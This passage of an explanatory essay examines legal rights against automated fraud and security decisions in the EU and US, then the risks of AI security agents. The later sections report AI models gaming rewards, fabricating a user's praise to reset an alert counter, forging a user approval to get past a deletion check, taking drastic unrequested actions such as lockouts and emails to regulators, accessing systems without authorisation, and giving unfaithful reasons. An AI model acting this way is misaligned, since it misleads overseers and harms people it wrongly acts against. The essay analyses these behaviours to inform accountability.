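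The rules apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore cover a bank whose staff approve every account closure without reviewing it, but not one whose staff investigate each alert. A covered business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

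California's exemption for security tools is narrower than Colorado's. Its rules exempt spam filters, firewalls and anti-virus software only if they do not replace human decision-making. The rules have no general exemption for fraud prevention, but a business may withhold details that would compromise its ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud. The customer can still learn that an automated system made the decision, even if the business keeps the signals it uses secret. This is close to the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg favour.

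Many bank customers will not benefit, however. The rules are based on California's privacy law, which exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, including most of the data a bank holds on its customers. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

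The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers more security systems than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that

1. rests solely on automated processing, and
2. has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The same two conditions apply whether the software uses machine learning or fixed rules, and whether the person lost a bank account or an email account. Automatically closing an email account that someone's business depends on could well meet both conditions, but sending one newsletter to the spam folder would not.

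An operator may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose such a law may authorise. Fraud detection is therefore subject to Article 22, but legislators can permit it on conditions.

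The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a person might get no explanation from anyone, because the agency would say it made no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

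The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning should apply to a fraud score. If a company sells scores to shops that almost always refuse buyers above a certain score, the company itself may be making the decision in the legal sense. The buyer would still have to show that the refusal had a significant effect, which is easier for someone who loses a bank account than for someone who can't buy a pair of shoes.

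An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

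For fraud detection, this last kind of explanation is the most sensitive, because a criminal could learn from it what to change. Under the court's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This allows an independent body to check the claim without revealing the model's details to a possible fraudster.

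### The Uber drivers

Operators can argue that a decision was not "based solely on automated processing" because an employee made it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this defence in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The deactivations clearly had a significant effect, because the drivers lost access to their work. A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation that its risk team reviewed the evidence and made the decisions.

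The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. It therefore held that the company owed drivers an explanation that would let them check and challenge the decisions. It also held that trade secrecy did not override the drivers' right to that explanation. The ruling did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

The case shows why the details of human review matter. A company that relies on its reviewers should be able to show what they read, how long they took, whether they heard from the person affected and how often they disagreed with the software. Banks that say a human always makes the final decision would face similar questions.

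The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its limits on automated decisions in a 2025 law. British organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Rules for banks and payments

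Some of the clearest rights in Europe come from financial law. When a payment provider refuses a customer's payment, EU law requires it to tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. This rule helps less when a shop's fraud tool stops a payment before it reaches the buyer's bank.

From July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will also fill part of the gap in the AI Act. A bank may use AI to help decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but a person must be meaningfully involved. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. Banks that fear revealing such a report may still say very little, so requiring human involvement may be more useful than the right to an explanation.

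### American credit-reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans some of their strongest rights against shared blacklists. It covers companies that collect information about people and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and certain other transactions. Under the act, people refused a bank account because of a ChexSystems report are entitled to a notice, a free copy of the report and a way to dispute mistakes. The company that supplied the report generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Unlike Colorado's new law, the act lets people sue. For a wilful violation, they can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving the size of their loss. Since the TransUnion ruling, however, they must show a concrete injury to sue in federal court.

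The act can apply to fraud tools as well as credit scores. Certegy and TeleCheck advised shops on whether to accept customers' cheques. In 2013 and 2014 respectively, each agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had, among other things, mishandled disputes. Companies that advise shops on whether to accept card payments do a similar job, but it is less clear whether the act covers every modern fraud score.

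The act's biggest gap is its exemption for decisions based on a company's own experience with a customer. If a bank closes an account because its own software flagged the transfers as suspicious, the act doesn't require the bank to notify the customer, even though the customer may lose more than a refused applicant would. A separate law on equal access to credit requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, but not when they decline a card purchase at the checkout.

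Americans have stronger rights against the government. The Constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they take away a benefit someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be offered a hearing before their payments stop. The rules vary by benefit, and a notice does little good if it never reaches the recipient, as claimants in Michigan found.

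### Who is entitled to what

The table gives the usual legal position for each type of system. "Article 22" means that the right exists only if the decision is solely automated and significantly affects the person. The American rows show federal law, and Colorado and California add the limited rights described above.

| System | Place | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
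| Spam filter | EU | No specific duty | No specific duty | Article 22, but rarely | No |
| | US | No | No | No | No |
| Email account suspension | EU | Yes, where the Digital Services Act applies | Yes, where that act applies | Article 22 | No general duty |
| | US | No | No | No | No |
| Social media ban | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a complaint to the platform | Yearly for the largest platforms |
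| | US | No | No | No | No |
| Card payment declined by the buyer's bank | EU | Yes | If possible | Article 22 | No specific duty |
| | US | No general duty | No general duty | No | No specific duty |
| Bank account closed over suspected crime | EU | Usually | Limited by secrecy | Article 22; wider for laundering checks from July 2027 | Bank supervisors can inspect |
| | US | Only if an outside report played a part | The report's supplier, but not the bank's reasoning | No | Bank supervisors can inspect |
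| Shared fraud database | EU | Usually, with exceptions for crime prevention | On request, with similar exceptions | Article 22 | Data protection authorities can inspect |
| | US | Yes, if credit-reporting law applies | A copy of the file | The supplier must investigate disputes | Regulators can inspect |
| AI that flags benefit fraud | EU | Yes, from December 2027 | On request, from December 2027 | Human oversight, from December 2027 | Mostly self-assessment |
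| | US | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a hearing | Government auditors can inspect |

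## AI agents that do security work

Laws that require reasons or human review assume that an operator can find out how it reached a decision. This may become harder when the operator gives the investigation to an AI agent, which chooses which records to read and which tools to use. Companies want such agents because their security staff can't keep up with the alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a measurement from one security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 1 in 10,000 came from a real attack, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

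### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a rule fires because a payroll clerk's account downloaded 3,000 files at 2 a.m. from a hotel's network. An agent might handle the alert like this:

1. It receives the alert, which names the account, the time and the rule.
2. It chooses a line of investigation, in this case suspected data theft.
3. It searches the company's security logs for the clerk's recent logins and downloads, and checks whether the hotel's internet address has a record of attacks.
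4. It compares explanations. A thief may have the clerk's password, or the clerk may be travelling and working late on the monthly payroll.
5. It closes the case, escalates it to an analyst, or acts, for example by disabling the account or cutting the laptop off from the network. At a bank, it might hold a payment.

*CORTEX* (2025) divides this work among several agents. One chooses the line of investigation, others query logs and records of known threats, and another combines their findings into a decision. In its experiments, this arrangement produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent.

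The choice in step 2 can determine the result. An agent that looks only for signs of theft may never check whether the clerk had booked a hotel, and may not have access to the bookings anyway. Text written by the person under review, such as an email or a file name, can also influence the agent.

Some agents restate an alert without finding new evidence, which *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents, calls "alert parroting". For example, an agent might report that the clerk's account "made an unusually large download from an unfamiliar network" when the alert already contained all of that information. The test's default assumption is therefore that nothing happened unless the agent produces concrete evidence beyond the alert. An operator could apply the same standard before letting an agent disable an account. Michigan's unemployment agency did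 the opposite when it treated a discrepancy and an unanswered letter as proof of fraud.

### How well agents judge, and who approves the action

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well language models separate real alerts from false ones. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack and 46 of 50 false alerts. On another, GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alerts and 4 of 5 real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, recognised only 14 of those 30 false alerts and would have treated the rest as real attacks.

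These are good results, but half of the alerts in the first dataset were real. If an agent received 10,000 alerts with one real attack among them and misjudged 8 per cent of the others, as Claude did in that dataset, it would raise about 800 false alarms. Models released since then are probably more accurate, but they would have to be far more accurate for most of their alarms to be correct in this example.

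The test also ends when the model gives its verdict. The test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) ends at the same point, after an agent starts with a single alert, searches live logs and decides whether to escalate. Neither test measures whether an agent chooses a proportionate action, such as asking the clerk to confirm the download instead of disabling the account.

Operators give AI tools different amounts of power to act on their own. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that looks for weaknesses in software, only suggests fixes for people to review. Meta's newer AI tools already enforce the company's rules on posts and accounts. Accuracy matters much more when a tool enforces rules itself, because nobody has to approve its decision before it takes effect.

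### What Uber's analysts found

The best evidence from daily use comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system there that monitors the AI tools employees use to write software. The system has run for more than ten months and checks over 10,000 sessions a day.

ADR collects the local records of tools such as Cursor and Claude Code every hour and reconstructs what the employee asked for and what the tool did. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a support ticket, but the tool reads secret login keys and contacts an outside server. The mismatch suggests that somebody has manipulated the tool. A language model screens every session cheaply and passes on anything doubtful. A second agent then investigates, and can read the source code of the programs involved, look up known attack methods and check company policy. If it still finds the session suspicious, the alert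 goes to human analysts, who labelled the alerts as follows:

| Analysts' verdict | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Real security problem | 34% |
| Real detection of harmless activity | 17% |
| False | 49% |

The most common real problems were passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company. Most of the harmless activity that ADR detected came from Uber's security staff testing the company's defences. If ADR had disabled an account after each alert, about two-thirds of its actions would have interrupted harmless work, and others would have locked out employees who had only made a mistake. Because ADR assessed sessions of AI tools rather than people, these percentages do not show how often an agent would wrongly accuse a bank customer or a social media user.

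In the team's own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. Li and Hu's team attributes the difference partly to the benchmark's mix of cases, which does not match how often each kind of incident occurs. Many of the false alerts were also cautious escalations of complicated sessions, such as those that analysed large amounts of code.

Zero errors in 260 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 260 tasks, that is about 1.15 per cent, which at 10,000 sessions a day would mean about 115 false alerts daily.

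Uber does let one part of the system act alone. A simple filter, which doesn't use a language model, looks for passwords and keys in an employee's instructions and can block them before they reach the AI tool. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real secrets. Li and colleagues automated this step because analysts couldn't review all the alerts, and by the time they saw one, the secret had often already left the company. The case for blocking before review is strong here, because a leak can't be undone and a wrongly blocked employee can presumably reword the request.

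### Exceptions that stay for years

When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exception so that the rule ignores a particular program or circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to these exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Across 8,234 changes over nine years, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added.

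The counts come from a program that compares successive versions of each rule. In a manual check, about 83 per cent of the additions it found were real, which would reduce the count of additions from 1,642 to roughly 1,360. The ratio should be more reliable than either count, because the program also makes mistakes about withdrawals.

One rule detects programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. Of the 27 exceptions added to the rule, 24 are still in force, and the other three were replaced with slightly different versions. Since October 2022, the rule has excluded every program in the computer's "Program Files" folders. According to a comment, users should replace this exception with the exact programs they need, but the published exception has not changed in three and a half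 years.

The researchers suggest that exceptions last because they remove the evidence that would prompt a review. Analysts reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing. Similarly, blocking a legitimate payment removes evidence that the block was a mistake.

These exceptions mostly create false negatives, but they may not help an innocent person with unusual habits. People usually add an exception after repeated false alarms, which popular software produces and one unusual person does not. The rules may therefore stop flagging common programs but still flag the payroll clerk. An agent that could write its own exceptions would probably add them faster than people do, and they would accumulate faster unless somebody also had the job of removing them.

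### Whose losses the agent counts

Critics of security agents raise several alignment problems, ways an AI system might pursue something other than what people want from it. One is that the agent may count only the operator's losses. A company that tells an agent to minimise fraud gives it the same one-sided goal as the shop that ignored honest buyers' losses when it set its threshold. The agent can then apply this goal to many more choices, such as whether to hold a payment, close an account or warn other firms.

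The team tuned Uber's ADR to raise few false alarms because each one sets off an expensive response by security staff. Uber's interest in avoiding that expense also protected employees. Uber would have less reason to avoid false alarms if another agent handled them for a few cents each.

Cheap investigation can also help innocent people. If an analyst could settle any case correctly for $2, the shop in the earlier example would block payments without review when the probability of fraud was above 60 per cent. A full investigation by ADR cost about 3 cents in the benchmark. If an agent could settle the shop's cases correctly at that price, the threshold would rise to 1 − 0.03 ÷ 5, or 99.4 per cent. Even a shop that considered only its own profit would then investigate almost everyone it now blocks.

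No agent settles every case correctly, though. When the evidence remains unclear, an agent that follows the shop's interests would still refuse a buyer who was 90 per cent likely to be honest. The fault would lie in the objective the shop chose. An auditor could check whether the agent's instructions mention buyers' losses, which is easier than working out what a tired analyst had in mind.

### Closing cases instead of solving them

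Operators often judge security work by numbers such as cases closed or time per case. An agent that learns to improve these numbers may neglect the purpose of the work, for example by closing difficult alerts without reading the logs or disabling accounts too readily. A disabled account produces no more suspicious logins, so an agent judged on repeat alerts would score well by disabling a user's account whether or not anything was wrong.

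AI developers have documented this kind of behaviour in training, where a model gets a reward for completing tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes computer tasks that started at a login screen without giving the model a password. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing common passwords. When Anthropic later tested its models on new tasks with the same obstacle, every model tried to guess a login every time. Anthropic found that around half of its training environments for computer use rewarded such shortcuts or allowed them, and it temporarily removed those environments from future training.

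Another incident is closer to security work. Somebody at Anthropic asked the model to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. The model made up a user's name, claimed that this user had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. In a real security centre, such a reset could hide that nobody was reading the alerts. Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the responses it monitored.

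The counter-argument is that people also work to targets, and that models are improving. Anthropic found that on a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 per cent of training episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier models. The rates may differ for security investigations. A company that measures only the number of cases closed cannot notice the problem, whether people or software do the work. It can check its agent by having analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases, including some that ended in a disabled account.

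### Acting without permission

An agent with the power to disable an account may use it when nobody wanted it to. The best-known evidence comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. In simulated scenarios, the model frequently took drastic steps such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Three conditions applied in these scenarios:

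- the users were involved in serious wrongdoing
- the model had access to a command line, which let it operate the computer directly
- its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly".

In one example, the model worked as an information assistant at a fictional drug company. While answering a simple question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects and deaths in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed American health regulators and copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even if this conflicted with routine procedures.

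Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler instructions. In 414 test conversations, a classifier found 58 cases in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Three other Claude models each had between 36 and 45 such cases. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these counts don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

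The drug company in the example was committing fraud, so the model had judged the facts correctly. The risk to an innocent person is that the agent misreads the facts and then acts boldly. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A more useful test for security work would give the agent records that look incriminating but have a harmless explanation, and count how often it locked somebody out.

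The problem persists in later models. NDTV reported that Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as better aligned than most earlier Claude models but said it sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions". The September system card describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that require human approval.

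In one case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, usually to finish a task the user had requested. Other automated checks stopped several attempts. But if an operator's agents produced a million responses a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly 100 such cases daily.

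Claude models have also affected outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models accessed real systems without authorisation, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. The testers had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and in the four incidents they had told the models that they were in a simulation. Because the tests measured hacking ability, they provide little evidence of how often an agent that defends a company would exceed its authority.

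The simplest protection is to not give the agent the power to lock people out. If it can only ask the clerk for a second proof of identity, it can't lock the clerk out for a week, however badly it misjudges the case. The account system itself has to enforce this limit, because requiring approval doesn't protect anyone if the agent can write the approval itself.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

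An agent can clearly explain every decision rather than just give a score, but a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the result. The agent might tell the clerk that the hotel's network caused the lockout. The clerk could then prove that the trip was genuine and still be locked out, because the agent had relied on something else.

To test whether Claude Opus 4's reasoning disclosed what influenced its answers, Anthropic put clues to the answers in some questions. When a clue made the model change its answer, the researchers counted how often its reasoning mentioned the clue. They concluded that models were "still far from perfectly faithful" in this respect. Opus 4 used the clues less than earlier models did, which left fewer cases to measure.

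Models have sometimes disguised what they did. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to have. The model submitted that answer but widened the stated margin of error to make the result look believable. Anthropic did not observe this in the final version.

Human reviewers also give reasons that differ from their real ones, but an operator can rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a person's. Suppose an agent says it froze an account because of a transfer abroad. The operator could remove the transfer from a copy of the file and run the case 100 times. If the agent still froze the account in 95 runs, the transfer probably wasn't the reason, although the file might contain several facts that would each have been enough. This is close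 to the explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone case.

An operator should check an agent's written reasons even when its verdict is correct. *SIR-Bench* notes that an agent can reach the right decision through flawed reasoning. In the next case, the same reasoning may lead it to implicate an innocent person.

### The same mistake everywhere

If many companies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 1 in 100 honest applicants, and a million honest people apply to all five.

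| | Refused by at least one bank | Refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Banks make independent mistakes | about 49,000 | almost certainly nobody |
| Banks make identical mistakes | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The banks make 50,000 wrong refusals in total in both cases. When they make identical mistakes, they wrongly refuse fewer people, but those people can't turn to another bank. A second opinion is also useless to them if it comes from the same model, as it might when an AI system decides an appeal.

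Dhananjeyan and Kumaran document a similar effect with rules. When SigmaHQ's maintainers add an exception to stop false alarms, everyone who uses the collection gets it, including companies that never had those alarms. Few users read the list of changes. This is evidence of shared blind spots in fixed rules. It doesn't show that AI models wrongly accuse the same people, and direct evidence for that is much thinner.

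Real companies using the same model would not make identical mistakes, because they give it different records and instructions. Using a different model as a check may not help much, though. In one of the datasets mentioned above, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each missed one of the five real attacks. If they missed the same one, neither would have caught the other's mistake.

One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can correct a mistake for everyone at once. But an update can introduce new errors just as quickly, so Li and colleagues use a fixed version of each model and repeat their tests before changing it. Shared databases such as Cifas already spread one firm's mistake to hundreds of others. An investigator can find and delete a false entry in a database, but a model's bias against a certain kind of customer isn't stored as an entry they could remove.

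### An old problem or a new one?

On one view, AI agents that do security work present an old accountability problem with better tools. Fixed rules in Michigan and human staff at HMRC both harmed thousands of innocent people without any AI agent. The remedies would also be familiar, such as notice, independent review of random samples, and a named person who has to answer for mistakes. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study fits this view, because the exceptions each had a sensible reason but pile up when someone is assigned to add them and no one to remove them.

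On the other view, agents create a new problem because they can do things that nobody told them to do. An operator can write a fair policy and require a person's consent, and the agent can still fabricate a quotation giving that consent, which Michigan's system never did. If the model learned this behavior in training, the operator can't remove it by rewriting the policy, and only the model's maker can fix the cause.

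An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers would give the same cases to human analysts and to an agent, once with vague instructions and once with clear limits and instructions to consider the affected person's losses. Independent reviewers would count unauthorised actions. The table shows invented results per 10,000 cases.

| | Vague instructions | Clear limits |
|---|---|---|
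| Human analysts | 30 | 3 |
| Agent, if the instructions are the main cause | 40 | 4 |
| Agent, if the model is the main cause | 40 | 30 |

Researchers could also keep the instructions fixed and change the model. Large differences between models would point to training, while similar results would point to the instructions or the cases.

The evidence partly supports each view. Opus 4 took its most extreme actions when its instructions encouraged it to act boldly, so operators can prevent some of the harm by writing better instructions. But the false approval in the Fable 5.1 case happened despite a rule that was already clear. The one-sided objective looks like an accountability problem, since an agent that followed it perfectly would still harm people. Unauthorised actions and unfaithful reasons are more plausibly alignment problems.

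The experiment would be hard to run with simulated cases, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of its audit conversations. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Operators could avoid part of this difficulty by having the agent investigate live cases and propose an action, while a person who has not seen the proposal decides each case. They would learn how often the agent proposed locking out someone whom a careful reviewer would have left alone, and nobody would lose an account because of the experiment.
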